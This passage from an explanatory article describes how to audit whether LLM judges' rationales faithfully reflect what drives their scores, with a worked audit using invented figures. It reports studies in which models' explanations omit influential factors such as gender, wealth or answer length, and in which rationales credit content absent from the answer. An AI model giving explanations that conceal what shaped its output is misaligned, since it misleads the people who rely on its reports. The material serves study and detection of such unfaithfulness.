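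This distinction helps explain a disagreement about hints. In some experiments, researchers plant a hint in a question and call the reasoning unfaithful if the model follows the hint without mentioning it. The 2025 study applied the three-dots test to these cases, and according to its title, reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Both tests can be right about the same answer, because the written reasoning can influence the answer while leaving out something else that also influenced it.

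If the judge gives its score before its rationale, none of these changes can affect the score, even if the rationale is as accurate as the stated-length judge's. With a reasoning model, a tester would also have to alter the model's reasoning, which users often can't see.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* provides some evidence from judges by comparing explanation-first with verdict-first prompts on the same answers. Explaining first made the judges stricter. Measured against the verdicts of a panel of three stronger models, they recognized fewer of the criteria that the answers met but caught more of those that the answers failed. The researchers suggest that an inaccurate explanation can mislead a weaker judge. But they changed the prompt format and didn't alter individual explanations, so the content of the explanations may not have caused the difference.

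### Comparing stated and measured influence

The most informative test measures how much each part of the input affects the output and compares that with what the explanation implies. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a general version in *Walk the Talk?*. In one example, which resembles pairwise judging, they asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a short description, was more qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

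The method has a second language model list the *concepts* in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and edit one at a time. For each concept, the researchers calculate a *causal effect*, which is how far the edit shifts the distribution of the model's answers. If *P* is the distribution for the original and *Q* the one after an edit, the shift is

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_{s} Q(s) \ln \frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}$$

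This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the edit changes nothing. If a concept can be edited in several ways, its causal effect is the average divergence across those edits. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations, across the original and edited versions, that imply the concept influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across all the concepts in a question.

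The table shows an invented result for the 88-word spoon answer and a judge that relies mostly on length. The judge gives the original answer a 2 in 90% of runs. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table records only whether each score is a 2.

| Edit | Runs scoring 2 | Causal effect | Rationales implying an influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the comparison of metal with wood | 70% | 0.15 | 100% |
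| Remove the account of the experiment at home | 30% | 1.03 | 0% |
| Replace "conductor" with everyday words | 80% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Make the tone more casual | 90% | 0.00 | 0% |

For the second row, the calculation is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.03. The correlation between the last two columns is −0.38, so the rationales are a poor guide to what affects the score.

The causal effects column also tests whether the judge follows the rubric. Removing the comparison should have eliminated almost every score of 2, but 70% of runs still gave a 2. If the rationales had always mentioned length and nothing else, the correlation would have been 0.99, even with the same bad scores.

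Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 medical exam questions. They used few-shot prompts and collected 50 responses for each version of a question. To get steadier estimates, they pooled information across questions, on the assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size. These are the average correlations, with 90% credible intervals:

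| Model | Social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model has the highest correlation on both tasks, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the models. Individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest causal effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

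Explanations can also leave out an important factor even when the correlation is high. In one question, a rich man and a poor man helped at a bake sale, and GPT-3.5 had to say who was incompetent. It scored 0.72 because its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had the largest effect. But the men's wealth had an effect of 0.28, and the explanations almost never mentioned it. A teacher should look at the separate rows as well as the correlation.

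The correlation also ignores direction. If a judge praised the detail in long answers but gave them lower scores, length would have a large causal effect and be mentioned often, so the rationales would appear faithful. A tester can detect this by recording whether each edit raises or lowers the score.

The edits also need checking, because the second model sometimes makes mistakes and some concepts are hard to change separately. For example, removing the account of the experiment from the spoon answer shortens the answer, but also removes evidence that the student tried something out. To find out which change affects the score, the teacher could replace the account with an equally long description of the kitchen.

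Matton and colleagues tested models that answer questions, not judges that apply a rubric. The label-swapping experiments compared a concept's stated influence on judges with its measured influence, but for only one concept at a time, such as the date.

A few-shot judge's input includes graded examples, and a rationale that cites only the rubric implies that those examples had no separate influence on the score. The teacher can test this by replacing one example while keeping the rubric and the student's answer fixed. A change in the score wouldn't by itself make the rationale unfaithful, because the example may have clarified what the rubric means by a score of 2. But the rationale would be misleading if the new example differed from the old one only in length or tone and the score still changed.

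## A worked audit of a few-shot judge

Suppose the teacher wants to know whether her graded examples make the judge rely on length. She gives it two sets of examples, one in which long answers score high and one in which length and score are unrelated. She then edits 200 new student answers and compares how the scores change with each set. All the numbers here are invented for illustration, except the results of named studies.

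### Two sets with the same content

The teacher writes eight answers of 20 words each and scores them on criterion B, heat flow. She then lengthens some of them to 50 or 90 words with remarks about the kitchen. These are the word counts in the two sets:

| Score on criterion B | Length-linked set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 50, 90 |
| 1 | 50, 50 | 20, 90 |
| 2 | 90, 90, 90 | 20, 50, 90 |

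Both sets have the same statements about heat, the same scores in the same order, the same eight lengths, and the same rationales, which mention only heat. They differ only in which length goes with which score, so the length-linked set fits both the rubric and a length rule, while the balanced set fits only the rubric.

Without this matching, something else in the examples could explain a difference between the sets. In *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2024) had GPT models score essays using 119 prompts with different examples. The models tended to give the score that was most common among the examples or the one that came last. Both tendencies were stronger in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-4. So the order effect that earlier researchers found with film reviews also occurs in essay marking, at least with these older models.

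### The edits

The judge scores each answer as written, again unchanged, and with padding. Here is the 25-word answer that earns a 1, padded to 52 words:

> "Your hand is warm, so the heat goes out of it and into the metal spoon, and that is why the metal spoon feels cold. We have a whole drawer of spoons at home. My grandmother bought most of them years ago, and my brother has one with his name on it."

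The correct score is still 1. The padding avoids the words "metal" and "wood" because a judge could mistake them for the comparison that a 2 requires. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, pads answers by repeating their sentences. This method is easy to automate, but here it would repeat the statement about heat, so a higher score might come from the emphasis rather than the length.

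For the last edit, the teacher removes the sentence about heat flow and puts neutral text of the same length in its place:

> **Before:** "Both spoons have the same temperature. Metal takes heat out of your hand faster than wood."
>
> **After:** "Both spoons have the same temperature. People in my family often argue about this at dinner."

The score on criterion B should fall from 2 to 0. The score on criterion A, which concerns the temperatures, should remain 1. If the score on A also falls, the judge may be reacting to the odd sentence about dinner rather than the missing physics.

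### What the padding does

| | Length-linked set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that rise in the repeat run | 8 of 200 (4%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Scores that rise with padding | 36 of 200 (18%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Rise beyond the baseline | 14 points | 2 points |

Subtracting the repeat-run baseline gives 18 − 4 = 14 points for the length-linked set and 6 − 4 = 2 points for the balanced set. The 12-point difference is the estimated effect of linking length and score in the examples.

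The baseline has to come from the judge under test, since judges differ widely in how many scores change on a repeat run. When Shah and colleagues reran their prompts, between 0 and 12 of each judge's 1,152 scores changed, about 1% at most, even though they had also changed how they sent most of the prompts. In the scale-reversal experiment, about one in seven of gpt-5.4's scores changed on a repeat run.

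If the two percentages came from separate groups of 200 answers, the margin of error for a 95% interval would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{200} + \frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{200}} \approx 0.063$$

The difference would then be 12 points, give or take about 6. The two baselines are also estimates, and although they cancel in the subtraction, including their sampling error widens the margin to about 7 points.

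The groups aren't separate, however. The same 200 answers went to the judge with both example sets, and a borderline answer may rise with either. A paired test takes this into account by looking at each answer's two results together:

| | Rises with the balanced set | Doesn't rise with the balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| **Rises with the length-linked set** | 9 | 27 |
| **Doesn't rise with the length-linked set** | 3 | 161 |

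The 9 answers that rise with both sets and the 161 that rise with neither don't favour either set. The evidence comes from the other 30, of which 27 rise only with the length-linked set. If the sets had the same effect, each of these 30 answers would be equally likely to fall on either side. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 27 to 3 would be less than 1 in 100,000. This calculation is *McNemar's test*, which Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used to compare judging prompts on the same 400 pairs of answers. The paired margin of error is

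$$\frac{1.96}{200}\sqrt{27 + 3 - \frac{(27-3)^2}{200}} \approx 0.051$$

or about 5 points instead of 6. To include the baselines, the teacher could repeatedly draw 200 answers at random with replacement, keep all the scores for each answer together, and recalculate the 12-point difference each time.

With only one class of 30 students, the same percentages would give a margin of about 16 points for separate groups, too wide to show that the examples had any effect. Answers that already have a 2 also can't rise. If the length-linked set has raised many long answers to a 2, the padding test will understate that set's effect, so the teacher should also report the rises as a share of the answers that started below 2.

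The test also uses just one set of each kind, a problem that a larger class wouldn't solve. Ahmad and colleagues tried five different single examples, and the judge's acceptance rate on NExT-QA ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%. Some of that spread may have come from the video model, which saw the same examples. With four examples, the range narrowed to 53.6% to 57.9%, excluding the set with three "yes" labels. They recommend averaging over at least four draws. The teacher could write five pairs of sets, each with new answers, and check whether the difference appears in all of them.

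### Why the heat-flow edit is also needed

A judge that gives every answer a 1 passes the padding test perfectly, because its scores never rise. Removing the physics exposes it.

| Judge | Padding raises the score | Removing heat flow lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rubric | Never | Always |
| Always gives a 1 | Never | Never |
| Uses only length | Often | Never |
| Uses heat flow and length | Sometimes | Sometimes |

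*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) also argues that an audit must separate sensitivity to the target from sensitivity to nuisance features. Its baseline for judges that compare two texts is how often they name a winner when the texts are identical.

The removal test covers only answers that make a statement about heat flow and received at least a 1 from the teacher and from the judge with each set of examples. Suppose there are 100 such answers, and removing the statement lowers the scores of 70 answers with the length-linked set and 88 with the balanced set. The judge therefore uses heat flow in both cases, but less consistently after seeing the length-linked examples. Combined with the padding result, this suggests that length has partly replaced heat flow as the basis for the score.

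Even with the balanced set, 12 answers keep their score after the physics that earned it is removed. The judge may be inferring heat flow from the rest of the answer, or it may be lenient. The teacher should also check how far the other 88 scores fall, because an answer that drops from 2 to 1 is counted among them but should have dropped to 0.

The replacement text needs to be the same length because otherwise a judge could pass by noticing that the answer is shorter. In Soumik's experiment, five judges with a minimal prompt compared 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer more often, by 44 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter one more often, by 12 points. The judges also compared complete answers with cut-off versions, and all five chose the complete answer in at least 88% of pairs.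 Soumik takes this as a sign that the judges recognize completeness, but a judge that used only length would have chosen the complete answer every time, because it was always the longer one.

### Reading the 36 rationales

The teacher now reads the rationales for the 36 padded answers whose scores rose with the length-linked set, alongside both versions of each answer. Here is how she might sort them:

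| What the rationale does | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions length | "A long and detailed answer about heat, so 2." | 5 |
| Credits content the padding did not add | "The answer says that metal takes heat faster than wood, so 2." | 19 |
| Neither | "The student shows good understanding, so 2." | 12 |

About 8 of the 36 rises are probably noise, since that is how many scores rose in the repeat run. The teacher can't tell from a single run which ones they are. The 8 is an estimate, and the actual number could plausibly be as high as 15.

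The five rationales that mention length may be faithful. They also show an error in the score, because the rubric gives length no weight. But the judge might mention length whatever score it gives. If the rationales for 23 of the 164 padded answers whose scores did not rise also mention length, that is 14%, the same share as for the answers whose scores rose (5 of 36). The remarks would then be no evidence that length affected the score.

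The 19 rationales that credit other content are the most revealing. The padding didn't change whether that content was in the answer, so the content alone can't explain why padding raises scores more often than a repeat run does. Suppose that in 8 of the 19 cases the student really did compare metal with wood, and the judge missed it the first time. Those 8 cases could all be noise, and their rationales could accurately describe a better second reading.

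In the other 11 cases, neither version contains the comparison. Those rationales are false whether or not the rise was noise. They could still be faithful in a narrow sense if the judge misread the answer and scored it on that basis. But if the padding caused the misreading, the rationale leaves out why the score changed. A teacher who saw only the padded answer could detect the false claim, but would have no reason to suspect that length had affected the score.

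The remaining 12 rationales are too vague to test. "Good understanding" could refer to the physics or to the extra sentences. These rationales neither support nor contradict the claim that the judge conceals its use of length, so the teacher shouldn't count them as unfaithful.

To find out which rises are real, the teacher could score both versions of the 36 answers many more times. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which ran each question 50 times, found that the gain in reliability levelled off after about 20 runs. Twenty runs of both versions would take 1,440 more scores, slightly more than the 1,400 in the audit. She should average only the new scores. She chose these answers because their original scores rose, so including those scores would make rises caused by noise look real.

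### Studies that vary the examples or the cue

No published study seems to have tested an LLM judge by crossing example sets with edits to a superficial cue, but several have done part of this experiment.

Wang and colleagues came closest, because they scored their edited essays both with and without graded examples. But they didn't pad any of the essays, or compare a set of examples whose grades were linked to length with a balanced set. *REPA* (2025), a study of judges for Russian text, counted how often judges chose the longer of two answers. One judge, GigaChat Lite, tended to favour longer answers both with and without examples. These were existing answers, though, so the longer one may sometimes have been better.

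Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, varied the examples and measured how much the judge was affected by the probability of a sentence's wording under a language model. They defined the bias as the rank correlation between this probability and the judge's score minus the human score. The judges saw either eight random examples or eight on which they had shown the strongest bias, always with the human scores.

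On sentences written from structured data, the second kind of example lowered the overall bias from 0.38 to 0.32 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.17 to 0.02 for Llama 2 13B. Both changes just missed the usual 5% significance threshold. GPT-3.5's correlation with human scores showed a statistically significant rise, from 0.48 to 0.58. This suggests that well-chosen examples can weaken a judge's reliance on a cue. But Ohi and colleagues compared different sentences instead of editing the same ones, so probable wording may have been correlated with other features that the judges overrated.

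The best evidence that a model can learn a length rule from examples comes from text classification. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) chose the longest texts with one label and the shortest with the other as examples. They then tested small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on texts of all lengths. The models did worse on texts whose length didn't match the examples with the same label. This effect generally appeared with about 8 examples and tended to grow as the number increased to 32. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words between the labels was enough to produce it. A spoon judge with only three or four examples might therefore pass the padding test but fail it after the teacher adds more examples of the same kind.

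Schoch and Ji also trained models to associate length with a label, then counteracted the bias by showing them examples with the opposite pattern. Si and colleagues found that corrective examples have limits. When they added examples that fitted only the intended feature, such as toxicity, text-davinci-002's labels matched that feature in 68.5% of the conflicting test cases, up from 59.1%. These averages cover several tasks and competing features, not just length, and come from an old model. Still, they suggest that the teacher should run the padding test on her balanced set too, since balanced examples may not remove a preference the judge already had.
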